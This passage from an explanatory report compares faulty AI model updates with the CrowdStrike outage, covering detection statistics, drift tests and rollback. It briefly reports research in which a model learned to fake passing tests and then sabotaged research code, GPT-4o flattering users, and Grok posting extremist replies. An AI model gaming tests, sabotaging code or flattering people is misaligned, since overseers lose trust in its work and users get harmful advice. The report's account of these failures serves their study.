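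Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers led by Miles Wang found that affected models had a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the original training text. Artificially strengthening this pattern made a model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. This suggests that many behaviours depend on shared internal features, so training that strengthens a feature for one purpose affects everything else that relies on it. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

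These experiments used harmful data on purpose, which no provider would do in a normal update. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They let a model learn to cheat on programming exercises from Anthropic's real training, for example by making a test program report success when the code did not work. The model then tried to sabotage research code in 12% of trials, but the researchers had first given it information about ways to cheat to make sure it learned them.

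A prompt can have similar effects without any training. Nikita Afonin and colleagues (2025) put 64 examples of bad advice on a narrow subject into the input of three leading models, then asked about other subjects. The models gave broadly misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time. Grok's July failure partly fits this result, since the retired instructions made the bot imitate whatever posts came before.

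No provider has attributed an incident to emergent misalignment, and GPT-4o's flattery was a much milder change than those in the experiments. The research doesn't apply to the Claude bugs of 2025, which came from the serving software.

### The incidents compared

In this table, times run from the moment the change first reached users.

| Incident | Cause | Share affected | Time to detection | Time to repair | Documented harm |
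|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Retraining that weakened the main reward signal | Unpublished; ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users | 3 days | 5 days, with a partial fix after 3 | Flattery; one reported endorsement of stopping a medicine |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised prompt edit | Unpublished | Same day | Hours to a day | Conspiracy theory in unrelated replies |
| Grok, July 2025 | Retired instructions added by mistake | Unpublished; Grok's replies on X | By the next morning | 16 hours until shutdown | Extremist posts; partial block in Turkey |
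| Claude routing, August 2025 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | About 3 weeks | 30 days; 6 weeks on all platforms | Worse answers |
| Claude stray characters, August 2025 | Misconfigured servers | Unpublished | Up to 8 days | 8 days | Foreign characters, broken code |
| Claude token selection, August 2025 | Hidden bug exposed by a fix | Unpublished | Up to 10 days for Haiku 3.5 | About 10 to 18 days | Worse answers |
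| Claude Code default, March 2026 | Less reasoning | Users who kept the default | Complaints soon after | 34 days | Weaker answers |
| Claude Code lost reasoning, March 2026 | Harness bug | Sessions idle for over an hour | Over a week | 15 days | Forgetfulness, allowances used up early |
| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | New line in the system prompt | Users of three models | Up to 4 days | 4 days | 3% drop on one evaluation |

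None of these incidents caused disruption comparable to the July 2024 outage. No airline or hospital is known to have stopped work because of them, and most of the people affected could carry on, with worse help than usual. But the faults lasted much longer. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, whereas the July instructions stayed in Grok for about 16 hours and the lower default stayed in Claude Code for more than a month.

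## Why is changed behaviour harder to detect than a crash?

CrowdStrike's engineers caught their fault much sooner than Anthropic's did, but they weren't necessarily more alert. The CrowdStrike fault crashed machines, but Claude kept answering despite Anthropic's faults, which made them harder to notice.

In 1983 the computer scientists Richard Schlichting and Fred Schneider described a "fail-stop processor", which halts when something inside it goes wrong, before any wrong result can get out, and lets other machines detect that it has halted. Windows similarly stops a machine on purpose to keep faulty kernel code from corrupting more memory. When a system fails silently, it keeps running, so there is no halt to detect.

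Most monitoring software counts requests that return an error or take too long. If the insurer's claims tool gets a fluent summary that leaves out the accident date, the software counts the request as a success. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of such failures, operators take between 24 hours and several weeks to notice a provider's silent update, because alarms based on error rates don't go off.

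Automation makes detection even slower. A programmer working alongside Claude Code can see a bad edit and correct it. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out that in an automated chain of tasks, the mistake may stay hidden until three tasks later.

### One crash or 4,200 trials

The July 2024 file would probably have crashed the first test machine that ran the right version of the sensor. Even if it had crashed only one machine in ten, a test on 30 machines would have had a 96% chance of showing at least one crash. Healthy computers rarely crash just after an update, so a single crash would have been a good reason to stop the release.

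AI models often fail tasks even when they are working normally. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks and an update lowers this to 57%. A single failed task doesn't show that the update made the agent worse, since the old version failed 40% of the time. The tester has to compare the two versions' measured success rates, and both vary by chance. In 100 tasks, an unchanged agent's number of successes typically varies by about five in either direction, which can easily hide a fall of three.

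If a tester gives n tasks to the old version and n different tasks to the new one, the standard estimate of the n required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, counting apparent rises as well as falls. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.60 and 0.57, the bracket is 0.240 + 0.245 and the denominator is 0.0009, so n is about 4,200, or 8,400 trials in all.

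Halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. Detecting a fall in success rate from 60% to 59% takes about 38,000 trials with each version. Rare dangers can take even more testing. If an update doubled the rate of destructive commands from one session in 10,000 to two, a tester would need about 235,000 sessions with each version to detect the change.

Running the same tasks on both versions reduces the number of runs needed, because neither version can get easier tasks by chance. The number then depends on how often the two versions get different results on the same task. Suppose 8% of tasks are solved only by the old version and 5% only by the new one. The net fall is still three points, but the versions disagree on only 13% of tasks, so about 1,130 tasks are enough, or 2,260 runs instead of 8,400. If the results on the same task were unrelated,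 the versions would disagree on 49% of tasks, and using the same tasks would save no runs.

Disagreement between answers never falls to zero, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to a flaky test, which can pass on one run and fail on another even though the software hasn't changed. Programmers treat flaky tests in ordinary software as a nuisance to fix, but nearly every test of a language model is flaky to some degree.

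A customer can run a paired test only while both versions are available, as in the weeks before a snapshot retires. When a provider revises its serving software, customers usually can't call the old configuration, so they can compare new answers only with old ones they saved.

A large provider may receive 4,200 requests in a moment, but it doesn't know which ones succeeded. The insurer may find out weeks later that a summary omitted something important, but it handles too few letters to notice a small change. Providers therefore rely on benchmarks, which have known answers but may not resemble customers' work, and on users' reactions.

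### Why the providers' own checks missed real faults

Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, results from its fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' unease.

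A larger trial wouldn't have helped. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all of these. More users would have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the new version, which was probably true. OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings to the model's training, so the trial partly measured what the model had been trained to improve.

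The company expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so users who noticed something odd that weekend had little reason to connect it to an update.

Anthropic's problem in August 2025 was closer to the one in the calculation above. The company normally runs benchmarks, has engineers try the model by hand, and releases changes first to small canary groups, but these checks missed the three serving faults. Anthropic later wrote that it had relied too much on "noisy evaluations".

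The routing fault would have been hard to detect with a benchmark because it at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if every one of those requests had failed completely, which is much worse than what Anthropic described, an overall success rate of 60% would have fallen only to 59.5%. A tester would have needed about 164,000 trials in each group to detect that drop. If the engineers had sorted the same requests by server type, a handful from the wrong servers would have exposed the fault, but they had no reason to do so until they suspected the servers.

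Users' complaints didn't lead the engineers to the cause either. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so the problems looked like random variation. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day Anthropic changed how it spread work among its servers, but nobody connected the two at first because the change seemed routine. To protect privacy, Anthropic also restricts its engineers' access to customers' conversations, particularly those that customers haven't reported, so the engineers couldn't see many of the bad answers. A Windows crash, by contrast, leaves a report that typically names the driver involved.

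In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had trouble reproducing the faults in Claude Code, partly because many of its staff used a different build from the public, one for testing new features. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning harder to find, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and automated tests rarely leave a session idle that long. It passed code review by people and by software, as well as several layers of tests.

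Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code to read, and Opus 4.6 did not. Better review may therefore catch more faults of this sort, because the mistake was in the code, whereas retraining can change a model's behaviour without leaving a faulty line for a reviewer to find.

### An audit from outside

Users with detailed records can sometimes detect a decline before the provider confirms it. In the spring of 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained about Claude Code on its GitHub page. She posted from a pseudonymous account that readers traced to her, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. InfoQ reports that she analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem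 first to editing files first.

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), gives the same counts in an analysis that Claude wrote from the user's own data. Claude's file reads fell from 6.6 per edit between 30 January and 12 February to 2.0 per edit between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and users' interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

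These measures come from logs the tool already keeps and don't require anyone to judge whether an answer was good. A change this large stands out from chance without careful statistics, but it is difficult to explain.

Part of the evidence is weak. A script that stopped Claude from giving up early went off 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before, but its owner wrote it in response to that behaviour, so it could hardly have gone off earlier. The user also went from running one to three sessions at once in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Some of the fall in reading could reflect different tasks or less attention to each session.

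benvanik's text blames a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display, and that saved session files no longer contained the reasoning, which could have misled the analysis. He named two changes that could have reduced reasoning. On 9 February, with Opus 4.6, Claude Code had begun to let the model decide how long to reason, and in early March the default level of effort had dropped to medium.

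InfoQ judges that the symptoms match the three causes in Anthropic's later report, though not every claim in the audit has been confirmed. The dates fit less well. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change that Anthropic lists. The data end on 1 April, so the reasoning bug of 26 March overlaps only their last week, and the new line in the system prompt came later. Only the lower default coincides with much of the decline. Cherny's change of 9 February fits the start of the decline better, but Anthropic doesn't count it as a fault.

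So the audit probably detected a real change and gave the wrong reason for it. Anthropic had the opposite problem, since it knew of every change it had made but couldn't see the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response in the meantime.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changes in model behaviour with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

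Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected to both measures. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really testing the numbers. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou counted as a failure to run. They later added numbers that were not prime, and the drop in accuracy was smaller, from 84% to 51%. GPT-4 had certainly changed, and the formatting marks could break an application that ran the code directly. But the tests were much weaker evidence that the model had become less capable.

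The study also compared two versions that OpenAI labelled as different. Researchers have since worked on detecting whether a model has changed while its name has stayed the same. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin test whether answers collected at two different times could have come from the same source. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, and suggests that developers pool their samples to share the cost. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead compares the API's answers with those of a copy that the tester runs, so it works only for models whose weights the tester has.

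Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to detect changes. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these numbers. The numbers vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages over two periods. It then randomly shuffles the records between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled averages differ by at least as much.

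The researchers tested log probability tracking on small models they had deliberately altered slightly. They report accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. Tracking log probabilities achieved 0.92 and would cost 14 cents a year for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

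The researchers then tracked 189 versions of models from 10 providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with openly available weights. They found none in OpenAI's 19 versions and one in xAI's 14. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Nobody confirmed a specific change, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Only 23% of the services the researchers checked returned log probabilities.

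Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. If two tokens are almost exactly tied for most probable, the model switches between them even at temperature zero, and a tiny change to the weights can break the tie so that the model picks the same token every time. The researchers send short random inputs three times each, keep those that produce more than one answer, and record 50 answers to each as a reference. Later they send the same inputs again and check whether both tokens still appear.

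If two tokens are equally likely and there are only three later answers, an unchanged model would give the same token every time in one case out of four, which would look like a change. With ten answers, the chance falls to 0.2%. The researchers reduce these false alarms by combining five inputs, and in live monitoring they counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They followed 53 services for 23 days and found eight changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI that it had redirected one Mistral model to another.

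Customers of the leading providers may not be able to use this method. It needs a temperature at or near zero, which Anthropic's newer models don't accept. It also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for detecting whether a company that resells access to models has substituted a cheaper one. The test asks the model to make simple choices, such as picking a number from a list, because models asked to choose at random favour particular options. Using five such questions, asked 250 times in total, it detected most of the 240 substitutions the researchers tried. The same test could compare an API's answers today with its answers last month.

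| Test | What the tester needs | Estimated cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Ordinary access | $332 a year | 0.88 |
| Gao, Liang and Guestrin's comparison of texts | Ordinary access | $146 a year | 0.67 |
| Log probabilities | An API that returns them | $0.14 a year | 0.92 |
| Tied tokens | A temperature at or near zero | $2.20 a year | 0.90 |
| Simple choices | Saved answers from a trusted source | $0.003 to $0.048 per test | High detection of substituted models |

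The yearly costs assume hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices. The first three accuracy scores come from one set of altered models and the fourth from a larger set, so small differences between them mean little.

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same, and that this effect varied widely between models.

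All these tests check for any change, whether or not it matters. The tied-token method scored 0.87 on models with a single extra step of training, a change few users would notice. An alarm is a reason to run more expensive tests, but it doesn't show whether the insurer's summaries have got worse.

These tests would also have missed most of the well-known faults, which reached people through ChatGPT, Grok's account on X or Claude Code's harness. The API could have passed every test while those faults lasted. Of the well-known faults, the tests could have caught only Anthropic's serving faults of 2025, and the routing fault affected so few requests at first that a small sample would probably have missed it.

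### Testing whether an application has got worse

Customers can check their own applications with regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of tasks after every change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a new model version if it falls below the customer's standards for safety or performance. These gates work for a snapshot that the customer can decline, but they can't block a change the provider makes to the model behind a name the customer already uses.

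*AgentAssay* (2026) adapts regression testing to agents whose results vary between runs. A tester sets the smallest drop in performance that would matter, runs the tasks on both versions, and reports a regression only if the statistical evidence is strong enough. Because the test checks only for drops, the 60% to 57% example needs about 3,300 tasks in each group instead of 4,200.

Few companies have that many tasks with known answers. If a company tested each version on a different set of 200 tasks, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 14 percentage points. If it tested both versions on the same 200 tasks, and they disagreed on 13% of them, it would have the same chance of detecting a fall of about 7 points. A small regression set will therefore usually show that an application has broken, but it will often miss a slight decline.

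The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured changes in how willing models were to comply with harmful requests, accept human oversight and turn down extra resources. He first compared two samples from the same model to find out how much of an apparent change was noise. He then trained two small open models on medical advice with increasing shares of subtly harmful examples. His test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points, but an average over all the traits would have missed the change because it was concentrated in a few of them. OpenAI's general tests of GPT-4o had missed flattery in much the same way.

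One of Kaplan's models reasoned before answering. Its answers barely changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful, although measurements inside the model showed a steady shift. When he turned the reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily too. He used small models that he had altered on purpose, so the result may not hold for a provider's ordinary update. But providers change how much their models reason, as OpenAI did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a company that tests a model only with reasoning on could miss a fault that appears if the provider later turns reasoning off by default.

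## How much does rolling back an AI update repair?

When an AI provider restores an earlier version of a model, every application that calls the model gets the old behaviour at its next request, and nobody else has to download or restart anything. This is the main reason to expect a faulty AI update to be easier to repair than the file CrowdStrike released in July 2024.

CrowdStrike withdrew that file quickly, but many computers that already had it kept crashing before they could fetch the corrected version. According to a company statement reposted by the blog Business in Words (2024), the sensor would have used the corrected version even with the bad file still on the disk. The number of sensors online took ten days to get close to normal. By contrast, OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o on 28 April 2025 and restored the previous version in about 24 hours.

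AI providers look slower to recover than CrowdStrike if recovery is timed from when the fault first reached users. Some users had the flattering GPT-4o for about five days. About five days after CrowdStrike released its faulty file, over 97% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault took 44 days to end on every platform. But users could keep working during the AI faults, so a day of flattery or misrouted requests harmed them much less than a day without a working computer.

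### What slows a reversal

Anthropic says that its models are too big for a single chip and that it splits each one across tens of chips or more. To restore an old model, a provider has to load the old weights onto chips that are running the new one, and those chips can't answer users during loading. Switching them all at once would stop the service, so the provider has to switch them in groups. A provider that kept spare chips running the old version could move its traffic back much faster, but it would be paying for chips that did no other work.

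OpenAI said its rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. It didn't say how much of the delay came from a shortage of chips. OpenAI also said that the system-prompt edit it made the night before had already removed much of the harm. Prompts are easy to change because they are only text, but the edit left the retrained weights in place, so the model was still prone to flattery.

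Anthropic also runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's TPUs, and it has to check any change to its serving software on each of them. Its routing fix of September 2025 took 12 days to reach all of its own platform and Google's Vertex AI, and two more days to reach Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic didn't explain why this took two weeks. The fix was new routing code, which needs more testing than a version that has already run for months. The fault was also rare on the two cloud platforms, so the last few days may not have seemed urgent.

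A provider has to know which change caused a problem before it can reverse it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic needed over a week to find the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. A provider can sometimes act without a full diagnosis, as Anthropic did in September 2025 when it undid its new token-selection code for Sonnet 4 despite being unable to reproduce the bug on that model.

Undoing the most recent change is a less reliable shortcut. If Anthropic had reversed its server change of 29 August 2025 as soon as complaints jumped, it would probably have sharply reduced the number of misrouted requests, but it would not have ended the fault, which was more than three weeks old by then.

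Sometimes the provider knows what it changed and disagrees with its users about whether the change was a mistake. Anthropic first tried to make Claude Code's reasoning setting easier to notice, and took 34 days to restore the higher default. OpenAI released its October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna even though the version it replaced had scored better on health questions, as Infobae reported. OpenAI was trying to change the older model's style, so it had no reason to go back to it.

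### What a rollback leaves in place

After Grok's extremist replies in July 2025, xAI had to remove the instructions that caused them and, according to the technology site Wccftech, also deleted the replies. It could delete them because Grok had posted them on Musk's own social network, but a company can't delete an email its AI has already sent to a stranger.

Suppose the insurer's claims tool can write to customers and update their files, and a faulty model records the wrong accident date in some of those files. The provider restores the old model two days later, but the letters have gone out and the wrong dates are still in the files. When the restored model writes the next letter to one of these customers, it reads the wrong date from the file and repeats it. The errors keep spreading after the faulty model is gone, and the insurer's staff may reasonably assume that the problem is over.

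Code is easier to repair because programmers keep a history of every change. They can remove a change an agent made if they know it was bad and nobody has built on it since. A programmer could search for the Thai characters that one bug put into some of Claude's answers, but a clumsy design that Claude chose because it had lost its earlier reasoning looks like any other clumsy design.

Decisions and advice are harder still to repair. If the insurer refused a valid claim because of a bad summary, the customer may have given up or borrowed money by the time anyone reviews the claim. When people have acted on a flattering chatbot's advice, the provider usually doesn't know what they did.

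Some effects may also remain inside the AI product. A chatbot reads the earlier part of a conversation before it answers, so a user who returns to an old chat gives the restored model the faulty version's replies as input. ChatGPT can also remember details between conversations. OpenAI found that this memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Both mechanisms probably matter little for most people, but they could matter for someone who spent that weekend in one long conversation about a personal crisis.

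### How errors add up

The damage that remains after a rollback depends mostly on how long the fault lasted. Suppose 10,000 companies each run an agent that takes 50 actions an hour, day and night, and an update makes an extra 0.5% of those actions wrong. The agents take 500,000 actions an hour in total, so the update causes 2,500 wrong actions an hour, or 180,000 after 72 hours.

In general, the number of extra errors is

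E = N × a × e × (D + R)

where N is the number of deployments, a is the number of actions each one takes per hour, e is the extra error rate, D is the time the provider takes to notice and diagnose the fault, and R is the time it takes to reverse it. The formula assumes that the fault stays at full strength until the end. If the provider moves traffic back steadily, the errors during R are about half as many.

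The table assumes the same imaginary agents ran for as long as some real faults lasted. None of these faults is known to have caused errors at this rate.

| Duration | Fault that lasted about this long | Extra wrong actions in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 78 minutes | CrowdStrike's file, until its withdrawal | 3,250 |
| 16 hours | Grok's retired instructions | 40,000 |
| 4 days | Claude Code's length limit | 240,000 |
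| 5 days | GPT-4o's flattery | 300,000 |
| 15 days | Claude Code's lost reasoning | 900,000 |
| 34 days | Claude Code's lower default | 2,040,000 |

If the provider takes three weeks to find a fault, about as long as Anthropic took to open its investigation in August 2025, the agents will have made 1.26 million wrong actions before the rollback starts. A 24-hour rollback adds at most 60,000, less than 5% of the total, so making it instant would hardly help. If the provider notices the fault within an hour, nearly all the errors happen during the 24-hour rollback, and a faster one would prevent most of them. Easy rollback therefore helps most with obvious faults, but most known AI faults have been hard to see.

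Finding the errors afterwards could take more work than the rollback. In 72 hours, each company's agent takes 3,600 actions and gets 18 of them wrong because of the update. If it normally gets 2% of its actions wrong, it also makes 72 mistakes unrelated to the update, and usually nothing distinguishes the two kinds. Checking each action for two minutes would take 120 hours of staff time per company, or 1.2 million hours across all 10,000 companies. Most companies would presumably wait for complaints instead. In July 2024, IT departments could at least identify the computers that needed repair by their blue screens.

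Many of the 180,000 errors would be trivial. In Anthropic's study of tool calls by agents on its API, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, about 1,440 of the errors would be irreversible. But the errors might not be spread evenly across an agent's actions. If an update made a model worse at reading bank details, they would be concentrated in payments.

### Models on computers and in cars

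The argument for easy rollback depends on the provider running the model. But Google's Chrome browser includes a small language model, Gemini Nano, which runs on the user's computer. Google told Android Authority that Chrome has offered it since 2024 and uses it for tasks such as detecting scams.

According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome checks for a new version of its built-in AI model when it starts, downloads any it finds in the background, and switches to it at once. Each update is a complete download because the weights can differ so much between versions. Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model* gives the file size as about 4 GB.

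Websites can use Gemini Nano through Chrome, but their developers can't choose the version. In Ellis and Steiner (2025), an exchange in a discussion group for developers trying out Chrome's AI features, Thomas Steiner explained that Chrome deliberately hides the version from scripts and that users won't know when an update has happened. A developer can check the version by hand on a diagnostic page. If a site's summaries got worse, the developer would have to ask users to open that page to find out whether they had a new model.

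Google's guide doesn't describe a way to return to an earlier model. If Google released a bad model, it would presumably publish a replacement that each computer would fetch the next time the browser started. This could take days for people who rarely close their browser or have slow connections. But a model that writes poor summaries doesn't stop a computer from going online, so the replacement would arrive without anyone visiting the machine. Users can also remove the model with a setting that Google began to roll out in February 2026. Before that, Windows Report says, Chrome downloaded the file again if a user deleted it.

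Google doesn't appear to have publicly withdrawn a version of Gemini Nano. The clearest example of a company withdrawing software from customers' own devices is from October 2021, when Tesla rolled back a test version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, less than a day after releasing it, because users complained of false collision warnings (Reuters' *Tesla pulls its new Full Self-Driving beta due to software 'issues'* (2021)). So a company can quickly withdraw software from machines it has sold, if they still work well enough to receive the older version.

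Stopping a release is easier than withdrawing it. In the spring of 2026, Tesla reportedly paused software version 2026.8.6 after owners of cars with an older computer, Hardware 3, complained that their cars drifted within the lane. TeslaMagz's *Tesla puts 2026.8.6 on hold due to HW3 bugs* reports that about a fifth of Tesla's cars worldwide had already installed it. Pausing the release doesn't fix those cars, so their owners have to wait for another one. The drivers' reports don't show whether the driving model or other software caused the drifting.

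A different fault in Hardware 3 cars left the reversing camera's picture blank for up to 11 seconds, and Tesla repaired it with a later release. *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* says release 2026.8.6.1 or any later one corrects the fault. Car makers often have to issue a newer release instead of rolling back, because an older version may lack fixes that the law or other parts of the car now require.

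A more worrying possibility is that an update damages the hardware. On 21 July 2026 Tesla widely released FSD v14 Lite, a compressed driving model for Hardware 3. Two weeks later, Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* (2026) described a growing number of owners whose computers had overheated, and some whose computers had failed. Tesla's software is supposed to disengage above 90°C, but some owners reported temperatures as high as 102°C. Stumpf, in *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers*, stresses that these are anecdotes, many similar cars work fine, and the cause is unknown. Tesla did not answer his questions. If the update is responsible, rolling it back would stop the overheating, but owners whose computers had failed would still need new ones. Such failures would resemble the July 2024 outage more closely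 than any change to a chatbot has.

Robotaxis are easier to repair because the company that writes the software also owns the cars. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi failed to stop at a flooded stretch of road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that all 3,791 affected cars received an interim update that same day.

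Waymo tightened the cars' weather controls and changed their maps instead of rolling back the software. It probably had no sound earlier version to restore, because the recall covered cars built since March 2022 and regulators estimated that every one had the defect. Waymo soon recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis again, over a fault involving construction zones. The software fix was still to come when Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* described this second recall.

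### Downloaded weights and retired versions

A company that runs a downloaded open-weight model gets no pushed updates, so it gets no automatic repairs. If the developer discovers that the model writes insecure code, it can publish a corrected version and remove the old one from its website, but it can't change the copies people already have or the modified versions they have trained and shared. Some owners will never hear of the correction. But a company that switches to a newer version and dislikes it can go back the same afternoon if it kept the old file, even if the developer objects.

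Customers of a hosted model can go back to an old snapshot only until its retirement date. After that, the provider may still have the weights in storage, but it is unlikely to take chips from newer models to run the old one for a few customers. The Romanian telephone company that found a newer OpenAI speech model worse than its predecessor had this problem. From OpenAI's point of view, the retirement wasn't a fault, so it had nothing to roll back.

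### Applications that have adapted

For customers, a rollback is another pushed update, and it can break products they have adapted to the new model. Suppose a software company finds in the first week that a new model is too agreeable, and adds an instruction to its system prompt to challenge the user's ideas. Its product works well for a month. The provider then restores the old model, which never flattered users much, and the product becomes argumentative.

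Providers face the same problem in their own products. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code for each new model because the models behave slightly differently. One such adjustment was the unsuccessful length limit of April 2026, written for the wordy Opus 4.7. If Anthropic had withdrawn only the model, Opus 4.6 would have run with instructions written for Opus 4.7. A safe rollback restores a tested combination of model, prompt and harness.

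A complete rollback also brings back the old faults and discards the improvements. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, users lost the update's fresher data along with its flattery. CrowdStrike withdrew its file, but the counting error stayed in the sensors. Until it could supply corrected sensor software, due by 9 August, the company relied on a new check to block the release of any more files of the same kind.

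Anthropic replaced its approximate token-selection method with an exact one rather than return permanently to old code that needed a workaround for a known flaw. Developers can set a limit called top-p that makes the model ignore the least likely words, and the corrected software sometimes places this cutoff slightly differently. Anthropic advised that, in rare cases, some users might benefit from adjusting the setting again.

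## Can AI services also go down everywhere at once?

AI services depend on networks, databases and server-management software, and some updates that companies pushed to these have stopped AI services for hours. A faulty update to the model itself usually causes bad answers instead of an outage, because slightly different weights produce different text, not an error message. People who expect faulty AI updates to do less damage than CrowdStrike's file, which crashed computers, often cite this difference. In June 2026 a government order also made a new model unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks, although nothing had broken.

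### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, passing on requests and filtering out attacks. If it stops passing on requests, those sites appear to be down even when their own servers are working.

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. The model's input includes a file listing the traits, or features, it uses. Cloudflare generates a new copy of this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly. That makes about 288 files a day, compared with CrowdStrike's 10 to 12 content updates.

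Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November 2025 its engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The query that builds the file asked for a table's columns without specifying which database to look in. After the change, the query also returned columns from the underlying tables, so the file listed features more than once.

The program that routes Cloudflare's traffic sets aside memory for 200 features and normally uses about 60. The new file had more than 200. The program detected the excess but had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which doesn't fully explain how it exceeded 200, since twice 60 is only 120.

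Cloudflare was making the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time. A query that ran on a changed part produced a bad file, and a query on an unchanged part produced a good one. As new files went out, the network failed, recovered and failed again, until every part of the database had the change and every file was bad. Staging the database change gave no protection because each file went to all the servers.

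The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected a problem three minutes later. But the engineers suspected an attack, because the errors came and went, which internal faults don't usually do. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's computers, also happened to go down, and Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks. By 13:37, the engineers were confident that the file was responsible. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had sent out an older, correct one by 14:30. Most traffic then recovered, though a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for most of the next hour. All systems were normal by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

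Some customers were still on an older version of the routing program, which did not crash when it read the same file but silently gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. At 13:05, the engineers switched two of Cloudflare's own services to an older version of the program to reduce the damage.

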